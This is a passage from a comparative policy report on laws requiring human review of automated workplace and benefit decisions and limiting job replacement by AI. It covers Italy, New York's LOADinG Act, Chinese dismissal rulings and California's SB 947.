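Since 23 October, employers have also had to assess the risks of AI at work and train employees on the specific risks, according to Coinlabs' *Intelligenza artificiale al lavoro* (2026). The June draft added AI to the risk assessment that employers must already carry out under workplace safety law. The bus company would have to consider, for example, whether constant scoring makes drivers anxious or encourages them to brake too late.

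The assessment could also help human reviewers. Someone checking 200 recommendations in a shift faces fatigue and stress, which safety assessments commonly cover. Italian unions could use it to raise caseloads, an issue the AI Act does not settle. It is too early to know whether inspectors or courts will accept this reading.

### A stricter rule for platform workers

A separate decree, number 208 of 2026, has applied to food couriers and other digital platform workers since 2 December. It implements an EU directive on platform work. NT+ Lavoro's *Piattaforme, subordinazione fino a prova contraria* describes the decree's presumption that these workers are employees unless proven otherwise.

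Platforms can cut off someone's income by closing an account, without calling it a dismissal. Article 9(7) of the decree therefore requires a person to make any decision to restrict or close an account, as NT+ Lavoro's *Su accesso e continuità del rapporto non può decidere l’algoritmo* explains. The algorithm may still assist that person. Under a rule like this, Uber could not have let software alone deactivate the drivers who later took it to court in the Netherlands.

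The July 2026 draft, quoted in Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Lavoro*, required such decisions to be taken "exclusively by a human being" and made them void otherwise. This is stricter than a ban on solely automated decisions, which a platform could try to satisfy by adding a brief human check at the end of an automatic process. The draft required a person to make the decision from the start. In practice, the difference may be small if that person sees only the algorithm's recommendation and a button to approve it.

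Two other parts of the July draft would make a token check harder to hide. A worker could demand a written explanation of an automated decision affecting the contract or working conditions, and the platform would have 15 days to provide it. Platforms would also have to assign staff to supervise the decisions of their automated systems, which would require some human work, though by supervisors rather than couriers.

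### Deciding about workers and replacing them

If Marco's company buys driverless buses and its directors decide to dismiss him, the rule on automated decisions does not protect him, because people made the decision. He would have to rely on ordinary employment law, which requires an employer that abolishes a post for economic reasons to show that the reason is genuine and that it has no other suitable work for the employee. These requirements can save an individual job, but they apply to any reorganisation and do not stop the company from automating.

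The same is true in a public office. Suppose officials decide 300 claims a week, and each takes an hour without AI. That is 300 hours of work, or about seven and a half full-time posts. If AI prepares the decisions and a proper review takes twenty minutes per claim, the office needs two and a half posts. It can comply with Article 14 of Law 132 and still have five fewer posts. If officials spend only five minutes on each claim, the office needs less than one post, and whether it still complies depends on how strictly a court interprets the official's power to decide.

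When the cabinet approved the drafts in June, it said that technology must not replace human conscience, responsibility and judgment, according to a summary in ANCE's *Consiglio dei ministri n 177 del 10 giugno* (2026). An office could meet that standard with one careful official or with eight. Galetta and D'Ancona likewise see the AI law as continuing a "traditional" Italian view in which technology serves decisions that remain the responsibility of human officials. That view concerns who decides and leaves open how many people an office employs.

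The transport union FAST-Confsal welcomes limits on algorithms, which it says may support a decision but not make it, according to Il Giornale del Lazio's *Roma* (2026). The union is concerned about software that assigns shifts, distributes workloads, reads vehicle data and suggests performance ratings, often in a legal grey area. These are real problems for people who have a job, but the union would need to demand something else for a driver whose route disappears, such as retraining or a guaranteed transfer.

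Employers can reasonably object to going further. A ban on public bodies moving any task to software would keep officials copying figures between forms while claimants waited, and Article 14 expressly calls for agencies to shorten procedures. The objection is weaker against a rule that directs some of the saved hours to review. The office with 300 claims could keep one of its five spare posts for checking doubtful cases and still save the other four.

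Italian law restricts the transfer of duties to AI in a few occupations. Judges and doctors must still make their own decisions, and professionals must do most of the intellectual work themselves. These are mostly well-paid occupations whose members already had considerable control over their work. Clerks, assistants and call-centre staff, whose tasks are often easier to automate, have no equivalent protection in Law 132.

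Collective bargaining could fill some of this gap. The new national agreement for central-government staff, which still awaits final approval, contains the first specific rules on AI in public employment, according to Businessonline.it's *Nuovi limiti all'IA nel lavoro degli statali e servizi con il pubblico* (2026). Unions could ask for agreements like this to include minimum staffing for review teams, or retraining before an office automates a task.

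## New York: one law for human review and for public jobs

New York's LOADinG Act bars the state and its local governments from using AI in a way that causes their clerks to lose jobs, hours or pay, and from moving clerks' existing duties to an AI system. Italian clerks lack this kind of protection. When the governor signed the Act in December 2024, it also required trained people to review automated decisions about the public. Legislators later repealed the review rules, restored part of them, and then repealed that part, each time before the rules took effect.

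### What the 2024 act required

State Senator Kristen Gonzalez and Assemblyman Steve Otis introduced the bill in June 2023. Noble (2025) reports that its supporters were concerned about AI's influence on decisions such as who qualifies for social benefits. For a year the bill dealt only with how agencies use software. According to the Manhattan Institute's *New York's LOADinG Act*, Gonzalez added the job protections on 3 June 2024, three days before both houses passed the bill. The institute is a free-market think tank that opposes the job protections, but its paper is the most detailed history of the law.

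The final text, the New York State Senate's *Legislative Oversight of Automated Decision-making in Government Act* (2023), defined meaningful human review as "review, oversight and control of the automated decision-making process". Reviewers had to understand the system's risks, limitations and functions, be trained to use it, and have the authority to approve, deny or modify any decision it made or recommended. Poland's employment offices would probably have failed this test. But the definition set no minimum time for review, and it referred to the process, not to each decision. An agency could have argued that it was enough for one trained supervisor to watch the system and occasionally change a result.

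An agency could not use or buy an automated system without such review if the system:

- helped to deliver a public assistance benefit;
- had a material impact on anyone's rights, civil liberties, safety or welfare;
- affected a right under a statute or the constitution.

The act counted childcare, housing and unemployment assistance as benefits, but not federal programs that the state administers. It covered both AI and software that applies predefined rules, so a New York agency could not have let a program like MiDAS find fraud with no employee involved.

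Agencies also had to assess a system's impact before using it, before any change that might alter its results, and at least every two years. They had to test it for accuracy, bias, security flaws and foreseeable misuse, and stop using it if the assessment found biased outcomes. Someone responsible for the human review had to sign the assessment, so the public could identify a person to question, although that person might have had no say in buying the system. Agencies had to send each assessment to the governor and legislative leaders at least 30 days before launch. They also had to publish it, but could redact information about systems that detect fraud, as MiDAS did.

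The job protections prohibited any use of an automated system that caused an employee to lose a job or reduced an employee's wages, benefits or non-overtime hours. Agencies also could not give a system duties that employees already performed, even if nobody lost pay, or future duties that employees would ordinarily perform. If the state had created a new rent grant in 2027, the rule on future duties might have stopped it from using software to sort the applications, even though no employee had ever sorted them.

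### Two rounds of amendment

Governor Kathy Hochul signed the act on 21 December 2024. In her approval message, quoted by the Empire Center, a fiscally conservative think tank in Albany, she wrote that workers should help shape the technology "as well as benefit from it" and asked for changes to the act. New York governors often sign a bill after agreeing privately with legislative leaders on a second bill, called a chapter amendment, that revises it. The Manhattan Institute reports that Hochul has done this with about one in seven of the bills sent to her. Because the negotiations are private, the public record does not explain why the review rules lost out.

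The first revision, S822, became law on 14 February 2025, according to the legislation tracker Open States (2025). The marked-up bill on the New York State Senate website strikes out the definition of meaningful human review, the duty to provide it and the ban on transferring future duties. S822 also ended the impact assessments. The sponsor's memorandum called some of the 2024 provisions unnecessarily burdensome, according to the Manhattan Institute's summary.

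In their place, S822 introduced two kinds of disclosure. State agencies must publish a yearly list of the tools they use to make decisions about hiring, pay, discipline, promotion or dismissal. The state's Office of Information Technology Services (ITS) must keep a public inventory of AI systems. A state employee can find out that her agency uses software to help decide promotions, and a benefit claimant can find out that a system exists, but neither learns whether anyone checked the result in her own case.

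S822 kept the bans on displacing employees and transferring their existing duties, but moved them into the section of the Civil Service Law that governs layoffs. It also narrowed the bans to "artificial intelligence systems", a term that excludes basic automation, whereas the 2024 act had covered almost any software that automates or supports decisions.

The changes were hard to follow even for the law's supporters. The February amendment abolished the requirement for continued human review of automated systems, but in June 2025 New York State United Teachers (2025), a union, told legislators that the amendment had required such review.

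The union supported S7599-C, which the legislature passed that month and Hochul signed in December 2025. The law extended the job protections to school districts and public universities. It also restored impact assessments, this time for every government agency in the state, including towns and police districts. Bloomberg Government's *Hochul Signs a Wave of Tech Legislation in NY* (2025) describes her decisions on December's technology bills as part of a long effort to find a middle ground between unions and industry.

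The restored review rule was weaker than the original. In the 2024 act, one section prohibited unreviewed systems, and the section on assessments referred back to it. The text published by the New York State Senate (2025) copied this cross-reference, but it now pointed to a section that only required agencies to list their tools. An agency would have needed an assessment signed by someone responsible for human review, yet no provision plainly required the review itself. The job protections also contained copied wording that did not fit. The sections on school districts prohibited the transfer of duties performed by "employees of the state", which does not obviously include a teacher employed by a district.

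Hochul signed the second revision, S8831, on 13 February 2026 (BillTrack50, 2026). It repealed the assessments and the review rule ten months before they were due to take effect (New York State Senate, 2026). It also corrected the wording on school districts and extended the job protections to counties, cities, towns and villages. The Manhattan Institute puts the full-time workforce of local governments and school districts outside New York City at 452,298 in 2022. The online code may still mislead readers, because its page *Automated Decision-making In Government Agencies* (New York State Senate, 2026), revised two weeks after the repeal, lists the repealed article as valid until July 2028.

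| Signed | Human review of decisions | Duties that employers may not transfer | Software covered by the job protections | Employers covered by the job protections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| December 2024 | Condition of use | Existing and future | Most decision software, including fixed rules | State agencies |
| February 2025 | None | Existing | AI that may directly affect the public | State agencies |
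| December 2025 | Only through impact assessments | Existing | The same AI, plus other decision software | State agencies, school districts, public universities |
| February 2026 | None | Existing | AI that may directly affect the public | As before, plus counties, cities, towns and villages |

The Manhattan Institute concludes that protections for workers grew while those for the public disappeared. The worker protections did come to cover more employers, but legislators twice narrowed the range of software covered, so the unions did not get everything they wanted.

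### What the law covers now

The job protections apply only if a system meets the definition in the New York State Senate's *Artificial intelligence (AI) inventory*, a section of the State Technology Law. The system must make predictions, recommendations or decisions, and do more than basic calculation, basic automation or following pre-recorded rules. Its use must also be capable of directly affecting the public, meaning that it controls, materially affects or meaningfully influences activities that bear on people's safety, welfare or rights. The examples include decisions about benefits, child welfare, policing, education and hiring.

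The test of public impact comes from an earlier policy for state agencies, New York State ITS's *Acceptable Use of Artificial Intelligence Technologies* (2024), which used it to identify the AI systems that needed careful management. The test makes sense for that purpose, but it is an odd way to protect jobs, because a clerk can lose work to a system that affects nobody outside the office. If an agency used AI to catalogue its own old files and halved its archivist's hours, the law would probably not help the archivist. An agency that replaced ten caseworkers with a fixed rule like Robodebt's income averaging could also argue that it was not using AI.

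The bans on displacement and transfer expire on 1 July 2028 unless the legislature renews them. The state's AI inventory has no expiry date.

Since the repeal, the LOADinG Act has not required anyone to review an automated decision about a member of the public. The ITS policy does require human oversight, but the state comptroller found in an April 2025 audit that the state had no process for monitoring whether agencies complied. According to the Manhattan Institute's summary, the audit also found too little central guidance and no working inventory of AI systems, more than a year after the policy took effect. In an opinion piece reproduced in *New York State needs better oversight* (Randall, 2025), the comptroller argued that better governance would prepare the state for future advances and build confidence in its use of AI.

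ITS has since published an inventory, which addresses at least one of the comptroller's criticisms. The finding about monitoring is more serious, especially now that no statutory review duty supports the policy.

### A chatbot, a drafting aid and an eligibility scorer

No court or agency has yet interpreted the job protections, so their effect on common uses of AI is partly guesswork.

Suppose a county benefits office has six telephone operators, and a chatbot built on a language model starts answering 60% of their calls. If the chatbot only gives out opening hours, it has little effect on anyone's welfare and probably falls outside the law. If it tells callers whether they seem to qualify for help, the law probably covers it, because a wrong answer could stop an eligible person from applying. The county then could not give the chatbot the operators' calls, even if it moved all six to other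 work at the same pay. It could probably run the chatbot at night, when nobody has ever answered the phones, because no employee currently performs that duty. The 2024 ban on transferring future duties might have prohibited the night service too.

It is harder to tell whether the law covers a drafting aid. For example, a caseworker might decide a claim herself, have a language model draft the letter, then correct and sign it. Read narrowly, the law does not cover the model, because the model decides nothing. The Manhattan Institute expects agencies to assume that the law does cover it, because wrongly clearing such a tool exposes the agency to a complaint, while lawyers face no penalty for being too careful.

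If the law does cover the drafting aid, it is still unclear what counts as a "duty". The caseworker used to spend fifteen minutes writing the letter and now spends five correcting it. If writing the letter is itself a duty, the agency has transferred most of it. If her duty is to inform the claimant of the decision, she still performs it. The second reading is more sensible, because the first would prohibit almost any tool that saves an employee time. But the statute does not define "duty", and a union could reasonably argue for the first reading if the agency used the saved time to cut posts.

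In the third example, a clerk who reads applications for childcare assistance retires. Instead of hiring a successor, her office buys an AI system that scores each application for eligibility. The law clearly covers this system. Nobody has been dismissed, because she left by choice, although a union might argue that an empty post is a "loss of position". If two colleagues still do the same work, the system takes over a duty that employees currently perform, which is probably unlawful. If she was the only one doing it, and the office waits six months before installing the system, the office can argue that nobody currently performs the duty. The Manhattan Institute claims that the ban prevents agencies from automating gradually as people retire. That seems right while colleagues still share the work, but less certain once the last of them has left.

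The outcome of the childcare dispute also affects the parents who apply. If the office wins, it can refuse a parent based on a score, and the LOADinG Act does not require a person to look at the file first. If the union wins, an employee keeps deciding who is eligible, so the transfer ban indirectly requires a human decision. This protection is unreliable because it applies only where an employee already does the work, and it does not require her to do it carefully. Most disputes would go to the Public Employment Relations Board, which handles public-sector labour disputes, and a refused parent has no obvious role there, so the protection also depends mainly on the union to object.

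### Overtime in Nassau County

The closest thing to a test case so far was not brought under the law. In September 2025 the Civil Service Employees Association (CSEA), a union for state and local government workers, filed a complaint with the board against the Nassau County District Attorney's Office. According to the Manhattan Institute, the union alleged that the office had used automated systems to enter case information, work its members had always done, without negotiating over the change, and that this reduced their chances of earning overtime. In October the union held a "Rally Against the Bot", where its local president, Kris Kalender, said that AI "should be negotiated".

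The LOADinG Act did not yet cover counties, so the union relied on collective bargaining law and its contract. The Manhattan Institute points out that a union could now bring a similar complaint under the act, though it might not win. The act describes partial displacement as a loss of *non-overtime* hours, wages or benefits, so lost overtime alone might not count. The union would do better to rely on the ban on transferring duties. The county could reply that entering case information is basic automation, or that it does not influence what happens to a defendant. The second reply would be weak if the system also sorted or summarised the cases.

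The Manhattan Institute found no formal dispute under the act itself. It cautions that complaints usually stay private until the board decides them, often a year or more later.

### The case for protecting duties

The unions have said openly that their main aim is to protect jobs. CSEA says in *This Year in Albany 2025* (2025) that it supported the expansion to protect employees from layoffs, terminations and cuts in hours or salary. The Empire Center reports that an officer of the Public Employees Federation, which represents professional staff in state agencies, told lawmakers that workers needed protection from losing their jobs to AI. According to Paul's *Protecting CUNY jobs from AI*, the union for staff at the City University of New York helped write the amendment that covers them.

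The unions also argue that their members protect the public. New York State United Teachers says human decisions must take precedence over automation where the consequences could be life-altering. Gonzalez and Otis presented their original bill as a way to make agencies' use of AI more accountable. The loss of caseworkers' checks under Robodebt partly supports the unions' argument.

Even with a ban on displacement, the ban on transferring duties is useful to a union because it applies earlier and is easier to enforce. Suppose an office gives five clerks' sorting work to an AI system but keeps all five. A year later it cuts two of their posts and blames its budget. Under the ban on displacement, the clerks would have to prove that the system caused the cuts, which is difficult when the office can point to several causes. Under the ban on transfers, the union can object when the office introduces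 the system, while the clerks still have their work and the office still has their experience.

The unions represent people who already have public jobs, not claimants or taxpayers, and their income from dues depends on the number of those jobs. The legislature dropped the review rules but kept the job protections, which mattered most to union members. There is no evidence that the unions asked for this, and the teachers' union was still arguing for human decisions four months after the first repeal.

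### The case against

The Empire Center objects that the state has long used technology to do more with fewer clerks. The number of state employees in office and clerical roles fell from about 43,400 in 1988 to about 14,700 in 2023. In the past decade, toll authorities replaced about 2,000 toll collectors with automatic systems, and the center credits those systems with cleaner air, greater safety, shorter journeys and lower costs. It expects the LOADinG Act to make services slower and more expensive.

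These figures show how much work a strict ban on transfers could have kept as it was. They do not show how many of the clerks lost their jobs and how many retired, which matters for judging a ban on displacement. The current law might also have allowed some of the changes, since word processors and electronic toll tags look more like basic automation than AI.

The Manhattan Institute argues more broadly that the law benefits public employees while spreading the cost across millions of residents, each of whom bears too little of it to organise against the law. It warns that the model could spread to private employers, and legislators have already proposed a surcharge on firms that displace workers with AI. The paper overstates the law's reach when it claims that the law prevents AI from doing almost any task that civil servants now do. The law does not cover internal systems with no effect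 on the public, and the paper names no project that an agency has abandoned because of the law. One study it cites found that an AI assistant raised the productivity of customer-support agents by 14%, but the agents still did the work themselves, and New York's law may well allow such assistants.

The Manhattan Institute and the Empire Center both claim to defend taxpayers and the people who use public services, but neither is accountable to them. The Manhattan Institute depends on donations, and both think tanks generally favour smaller and cheaper government. They are also not fully independent of each other, because Ken Girardin criticised the act as an Empire Center analyst and now works at the Manhattan Institute.

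The objection to the transfer ban is strongest when a transfer would help the public and no employee would lose anything. Suppose an office's staff spend 200 hours a week copying figures from payslips and 100 hours reviewing 300 claims, which gives each claim twenty minutes. If an AI system copied the figures, the same staff could spend an hour on each claim. A ban on displacement would allow this, because everyone would keep their job, hours and pay. But the ban on transfers would probably prohibit it, because copying is an existing duty and the figures influence who gets a benefit. New York's law could therefore block one of the few ways to make time for careful review without hiring anyone.

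A better rule might allow a transfer if the agency guarantees the employees' jobs and commits to using the saved hours to review decisions. New York's unions and agencies cannot easily create that exception by agreement. The Manhattan Institute regards the protections as a legal minimum that the parties cannot bargain away, and a neighbouring provision of the Civil Service Law, as published by the New York State Senate, preserves agreements that give employees greater rights. A union could choose not to complain about a transfer it liked, but an agency might not want to build a service that depends on that choice.

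### A year's notice

A bill introduced in April 2026 would add a duty to negotiate with unions to the existing bans. Legilist's *S 10025* (2026) lists Senator Michelle Hinchey as the sponsor. Public employers would have to notify unions at least twelve months before starting to acquire or deploy AI that would change the nature of the work, require training or eliminate tasks or jobs. According to BillTrack50's *NY S10025* (2026), the notice would have to include an analysis of the impact on workers, likely gaps in their skills and any plans for retraining. The employer would then have to bargain over the purchase, the transition for affected workers and their training for new roles.

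This would suit the payslip example better than a ban, because the union could ask for written guarantees about jobs and review time before the office bought anything. It would have given CSEA the negotiation it wanted in Nassau County. But the bill would leave the transfer ban in place, so the two sides could spend months negotiating over a change that would still be unlawful.

The notice period is also long. The bill counts a request for information as procurement, so an agency would have to wait a year before formally asking suppliers what they sell. By then, the analysis it gave the union might describe a product that no longer existed. Three months' notice before a request for information, and a longer period before deployment, would give the union time to negotiate over a system that both sides could examine.

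The bill went to the Senate's Internet and Technology Committee on 18 May 2026, its last recorded action. If it does not pass by the end of the year, a legislator will have to reintroduce it in the session that starts in January 2027. An agency that gave notice under such a law in mid-2027 could not approach suppliers until mid-2028, about when the bans on displacement and transfer are due to expire.

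## China and California: dismissal because of AI and dismissal by AI

New York's job protections cover public employees whose work an AI system takes over. They do not cover private workers, or anyone whom software selects for dismissal while the job continues. A worker is dismissed because of AI when the employer ends the job because a system now does it, and dismissed by AI when software selects the worker to dismiss, perhaps because of a low speed score. In the second case, the employer may hire a replacement. Since late 2025, Chinese arbitrators and courts have published rulings in favor of workers dismissed because of AI. California passed a law on dismissal by AI in September 2026.

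### A map-data collector in Beijing

CGTN (2025) reports that a man surnamed Liu had collected map data by hand for a technology company since July 2009. In early 2024 the company switched to collecting the data with AI and closed his department, and it dismissed him at the end of that year.

The company relied on a provision of China's Labour Contract Law that lets an employer end a contract when a "major change in objective circumstances" has made it impossible to carry out. According to CBL Translations' *AI layoff compliance explained*, the employer must first try to negotiate a change to the contract. If that fails, it must pay severance and give either 30 days' written notice or an extra month's pay.

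Liu's arbitration panel applied Beijing guidance that the change must be one neither side could have foreseen when they signed the contract, typically a natural disaster or a new law that forces a company to move or stop production. According to Huanqiu's *员工因岗位被AI替代遭解雇 北京仲裁案例明确:构成违法解除*, the panel held that adopting AI was different because the company had chosen to do so to stay competitive, and that by dismissing Liu it had passed an ordinary business risk on to him. The panel ruled the dismissal unlawful and awarded compensation. Leodex's *Beijing rules AI automation cannot justify mass layoffs, orders compensation*, a less established source, puts the amount at 791,815 yuan.

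CBL Translations notes that courts have wide discretion over what counts as a major change, so another panel might have accepted the company's argument. China's former labour ministry gave restructuring and a new business model as examples, and companies usually cite those too.

### A quality checker in Hangzhou

Courts in Hangzhou, a centre of China's AI industry, reached the same result. A man called Zhou (a pseudonym) joined a technology company there in 2022 to check whether an AI model answered users correctly. In 2025 the company told him that the improved model could do the checking itself, according to DW (2026). It offered him a demotion from supervisor to ordinary employee, with his monthly pay cut from 25,000 yuan to 15,000. When he refused, the company dismissed him and offered 311,695 yuan in compensation.

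Zhou won at arbitration. The company then sued, lost in a district court and lost again on appeal. Fisher Phillips' *Chinese court rules employer can't fire worker because AI took his job* gives two grounds for the appeal ruling. First, replacing staff with AI was not a major change in objective circumstances. The company had found a cheaper way to do Zhou's work, but it was not closing down or losing money. Second, a 40% pay cut made the offer of another post unreasonable.

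The company had to pay Zhou more than 260,000 yuan (about US$38,000), calculated at twice the ordinary severance rate. The Hangzhou government's *Chinese court defends labor rights in new AI-replacement case* (2026) describes the award as additional compensation, so it may have come on top of the original offer.

Michigan Public's *China's courts side with workers displaced by AI, but job anxiety persists* (2026) describes a third case, from Guangzhou, in which an employer dismissed a graphic designer surnamed Wei after AI took over his work. The employer paid him 41,000 yuan in severance, and the court ordered it to pay another 35,000.

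All three men received money, and none is reported to have got his job back. The Star's *Fired over AI, vindicated by court* (2026) therefore overstates the rulings' effect when it reports that they make employers responsible for keeping such workers on the payroll. The rulings make replacement more expensive but don't prevent it. Zhou's 260,000 yuan is a little over ten months of his old salary, so a company with a cheap replacement could recover it within a year. The rulings probably deter employers most from replacing people like Liu, because severance rises with length of service.

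### What Chinese employers may still do

An employer may still adopt AI and negotiate a departure that the worker accepts. According to Caixin Global's *Chinese courts rule companies cannot fire workers simply to replace them* (2026), an employer that wants to change a worker's job must retrain them or offer a reasonable alternative. The judge in Wei's case also wrote that companies should offer another position or training before ending a contract. Zhou's case shows that a 40% pay cut is too large, but it does not settle whether a 10% cut would be.

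Companies in real financial trouble have other legal grounds for dismissal. An employer that is losing money and also adopting AI could blame a dismissal on the losses, and a tribunal would have to work out which was the real reason.

The Chinese rulings are stricter than German law on dismissing workers replaced by AI, because they do not accept automation as a major change in circumstances. According to DW, a German employer can dismiss someone whose work AI has taken over if the post has gone for good, the business decision is reasonable and the company has no other post for that person. Italy has similar requirements, so automation can be a valid reason for dismissal in both countries.

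It is uncertain how much the rulings will influence later cases. Beijing's labour bureau published Liu's case on 26 December 2025 as one of the city's ten "typical" arbitration cases of the year, according to the law firm Taylor Wessing (2026). The Hangzhou court published Zhou's case in a similar collection in April 2026, and his lawyer expects more workers to bring claims as a result. By publishing the cases, the authorities show judges and employers which outcome they consider right, but the rulings do not formally bind courts in other provinces.

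Workers also have to enforce their rights. Eli Friedman, who studies Chinese labour at Cornell University, told NPR that the Chinese state lacks the capacity or interest to enforce its own laws rigorously. Zhou won his case, but he is 35, an age many Chinese technology companies consider too old.

The Chinese government wants companies to adopt AI throughout the economy, but it also wants to limit job losses. About 17% of young people are unemployed, and many workers fear replacement. The Hangzhou court tried to reconcile these aims by writing that AI should serve "liberating labour, promoting employment and improving people's livelihood". A member of the national legislature has proposed special unemployment insurance for people displaced by AI. The Star reports that, for now, the authorities mostly encourage companies to hold off on layoffs, which leaves individual employers to bear much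 of the cost of national policy.

### What California's SB 947 requires

Suppose Lin answers a city's helpline for a private contractor. Software scores the operators and recommends dismissing her because her calls average nine minutes and the target is six. Her calls are long because she takes the callers who need an interpreter.

From 1 July 2027, California's SB 947 will regulate what Lin's employer can do with that recommendation. The law, whose final text appears in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), covers public and private employers. It bars them from relying *solely* on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone, so the software could not send Lin a dismissal letter by itself.

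If the employer relies *primarily* on the system, a human reviewer must corroborate the decision. The reviewer can use the data behind the system's output or other relevant information, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. If the reviewer cannot corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the employer may not use it to discipline or dismiss Lin.

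When the employer tells Lin she is dismissed, it must also give her a separate notice in plain language. In the notice, the employer must state that it relied primarily on an automated system and that a human corroborated the output, and it must name someone she can contact. She can then ask for a "meaningful, objective description" of her own data.

The law does not define "primarily". An employer could claim that the score was only one of several factors, and then it would not have to corroborate the score or notify Lin. If the case reaches the authorities and they show that the employer used such a system, the employer must prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This reversed burden of proof is valuable, but Lin may never complain if nobody has told her that software was involved.

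California's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors can enforce the law, with a penalty of $500 per violation. The Commissioner can also seek remedies such as reinstatement, according to *Robots Can Recommend, But Real People Must Pull the Trigger* (2026), by the employers' law firm CDF Labor Law. Lin cannot sue under SB 947 herself, as the law professor Robin Feldman notes in a comment quoted in SmarterArticles' *No Robo Bosses Act* (2026). In Italy, by contrast, a worker can ask a court to treat a solely automated dismissal as void.

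The penalty alone may be too small to change employers' behavior much. Suppose a proper review takes two hours and costs $100. An employer that skips it saves money on average if the authorities catch fewer than one violation in five and don't also win damages or reinstatement.

### Checking the system against its own figures

SmarterArticles objects that the reviewer may only be checking "a machine's homework using the machine's own numbers". Lin's manager could open the call log, see that her average is nine minutes and confirm the recommendation, but that figure does not show why her calls are long. The manager would have to talk to Lin or listen to some calls to find out, and the law does not require either.

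A right to override may change little in practice either. In 2018 a lawyer for Amazon told a US labour regulator that the company's system generated warnings and dismissals over productivity "without input from supervisors". Amazon denied that it dismissed anyone automatically and said supervisors could override the process. Amazon dismissed roughly 300 workers for inefficiency in a little over a year at the Baltimore warehouse concerned, which had about 2,500 full-time workers. A regulator would also need to know how often supervisors stepped in, which these figures do not show.

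The objection is strong, but the system's own data can be useful if it includes the original recordings. *SB 947* (2026), the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's analysis of an earlier draft, describes AI cameras in delivery vans that penalised drivers when other cars cut them off. A reviewer who watched the video could see what had happened, but the law also allows a reviewer to check only the number of incidents, which would confirm the mistake.

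CDF Labor Law advises employers to have the reviewer look at evaluations, personnel files, work product and interviews, although the law presents these as options. Cautious employers may follow this advice, particularly because they might later have to prove that they complied.

### From SB 7 to SB 947

Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed an earlier bill, SB 7, on 13 October 2025. In his veto message, reproduced by the Assembly committee, he criticized "unfocused notification requirements" that applied to even the most innocuous tools. He also objected to a ban on using customer ratings as the main input for these tools, because employers could use ratings to reward good staff.

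Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote both bills, dropped the ban on customer ratings from SB 947. He also dropped the requirements that employers notify workers before using a system and tell job applicants about it. Advance notice would have helped Lin if her employer wrongly denied relying on her score, because she would already have known that the software existed.

Legislators weakened SB 947 further before they passed it. An early version let workers sue for damages, as successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show, but legislators removed that right. More changes came after June:

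| | June 2026 draft | Signed law |
|---|---|---|
| Check when the employer relies primarily on a system | Independent investigation by a human | Corroboration, which may use the system's own data |
| People protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Access to data | Copy of the latest 12 months | Description of the data |
| Predictions about workers | No predicting behaviour to make employment decisions | No predicting and punishing the use of legal rights |

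The first change hurts Lin most, because an investigator would have had a reason to ask her about the long calls. The second change leaves out contractors such as app-based drivers, although software may control their work more closely than an office employee's.

### What employers objected to

The California Chamber of Commerce led a coalition of business groups against the bill. They argued that it regulated low-risk tools, imposed heavy compliance costs, and exposed employers to expensive litigation over any mistake. They also warned that it would discourage companies from developing tools that could reduce bias in decisions about workers. The League of California Cities and several counties opposed the bill too, because it also covered them as employers.

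The warning about litigation is weaker now that workers cannot sue under the law themselves. Compliance does have costs, but many of them arise only when an employer wants to discipline or dismiss someone mainly because of a system's output. Two hours of a manager's time is not much to spend checking a decision that could end someone's income.

A score may be less biased than a supervisor's opinion, and a reviewer who can block dismissals could protect the workers she likes and let the others be dismissed. An employer could check for this favoritism by comparing which recommendations its reviewers reject for different groups of workers, but SB 947 does not require it to keep records of these rejections.

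### What California does about replacement

Most private employment in California is "at will", so an employer can dismiss someone without giving a reason. SB 947 does not stop an employer from replacing Lin with a chatbot. A companion law, SB 951, deals with replacement but only requires disclosure. Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) explains that if AI wholly or substantially causes a mass layoff, relocation or closure, the employer must add information about it to the advance notice that state law already requires. This could help the state measure job losses, but it does not give anyone a right to keep their job.

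A few public employees have stronger protection. According to the California Federation of Labor Unions (2026), Newsom also signed SB 928, which prohibits replacing California State University's teaching staff with AI, and AB 2148, which requires public school employees to be people. But Merchant (2026) reports in *California just passed the strongest AI labor laws in the US* that Newsom vetoed a bill that would have made public employers give unions 45 days' notice before buying or introducing AI that affects their members. That notice period is much shorter than the year proposed in New York.

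### One helpline operator under both regimes

If Lin worked in Hangzhou and her employer dismissed her because a chatbot now answered her calls, she would have a good claim. The employer would have to offer her training or a comparable post, or negotiate her departure. If it did none of these, she could seek double severance. In California, the same dismissal would normally be lawful, and SB 947 would not apply because managers had made the decision without relying on a score.

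Suppose the company still needs human operators but dismisses Lin because of her nine-minute average. In California a person must corroborate the decision, and Lin receives a notice. In Hangzhou the rulings on replacement do not help her, because AI has not taken over her job. She would have to rely on ordinary dismissal law, which requires the employer to have a valid ground. China's data protection law also lets people refuse significant decisions made by software alone, but the reported rulings do not deal with that right.

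Both problems can arise at once. Suppose the company has 150 operators, installs a chatbot and dismisses the 60 with the lowest scores. In China, all 60 could argue that the chatbot did not justify dismissing them, regardless of how the company chose them. In California, the company would have to mention the chatbot in its layoff notice, and probably have a person corroborate each choice. A careful reviewer might discover why Lin's calls are long and take her off the list, but the company could then dismiss the operator with the next-lowest score.

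## What is gained and lost by keeping people in the work

The Chinese rulings and New York's ban on transferring duties both treat replacing a worker as a harm that employers should avoid or pay for. But replacement also frees time and money, which a public office can spend on the people it serves. The value of the labour principle depends on how well it settles who should get those gains, and whether workers can have a share without a rule that stops their tasks from changing.

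### What automation does to the demand for workers

The economists Daron Acemoglu and Pascual Restrepo set out a widely used way to analyse how automation affects workers in *Automation and New Tasks* (2019). They treat production as a set of tasks, each done by people or machines. Automation displaces people from the tasks it takes over. It also lowers costs, so customers buy more and employers need more people for the remaining tasks (the productivity effect). Technology can also create new tasks that people do better than machines, as computers created work for programmers.

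In a simple version of the model, where all tasks account for equal shares of spending, total pay equals the share of tasks that people perform multiplied by the value of output. Suppose automation reduces that share from 60% to 54%. Output must then grow by 11% for total pay to stay the same, because 54% of 111 is about 60. If new tasks raise the share to 57%, growth of 5.3% is enough. Automation can therefore raise or lower the demand for workers, depending on how much people's share of tasks falls and how much output grows. The French Treasury's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Effects on Employment* (DG Trésor, 2026) weighs displacement against productivity in the same way and concludes that studies cannot yet determine AI's total effect on jobs.

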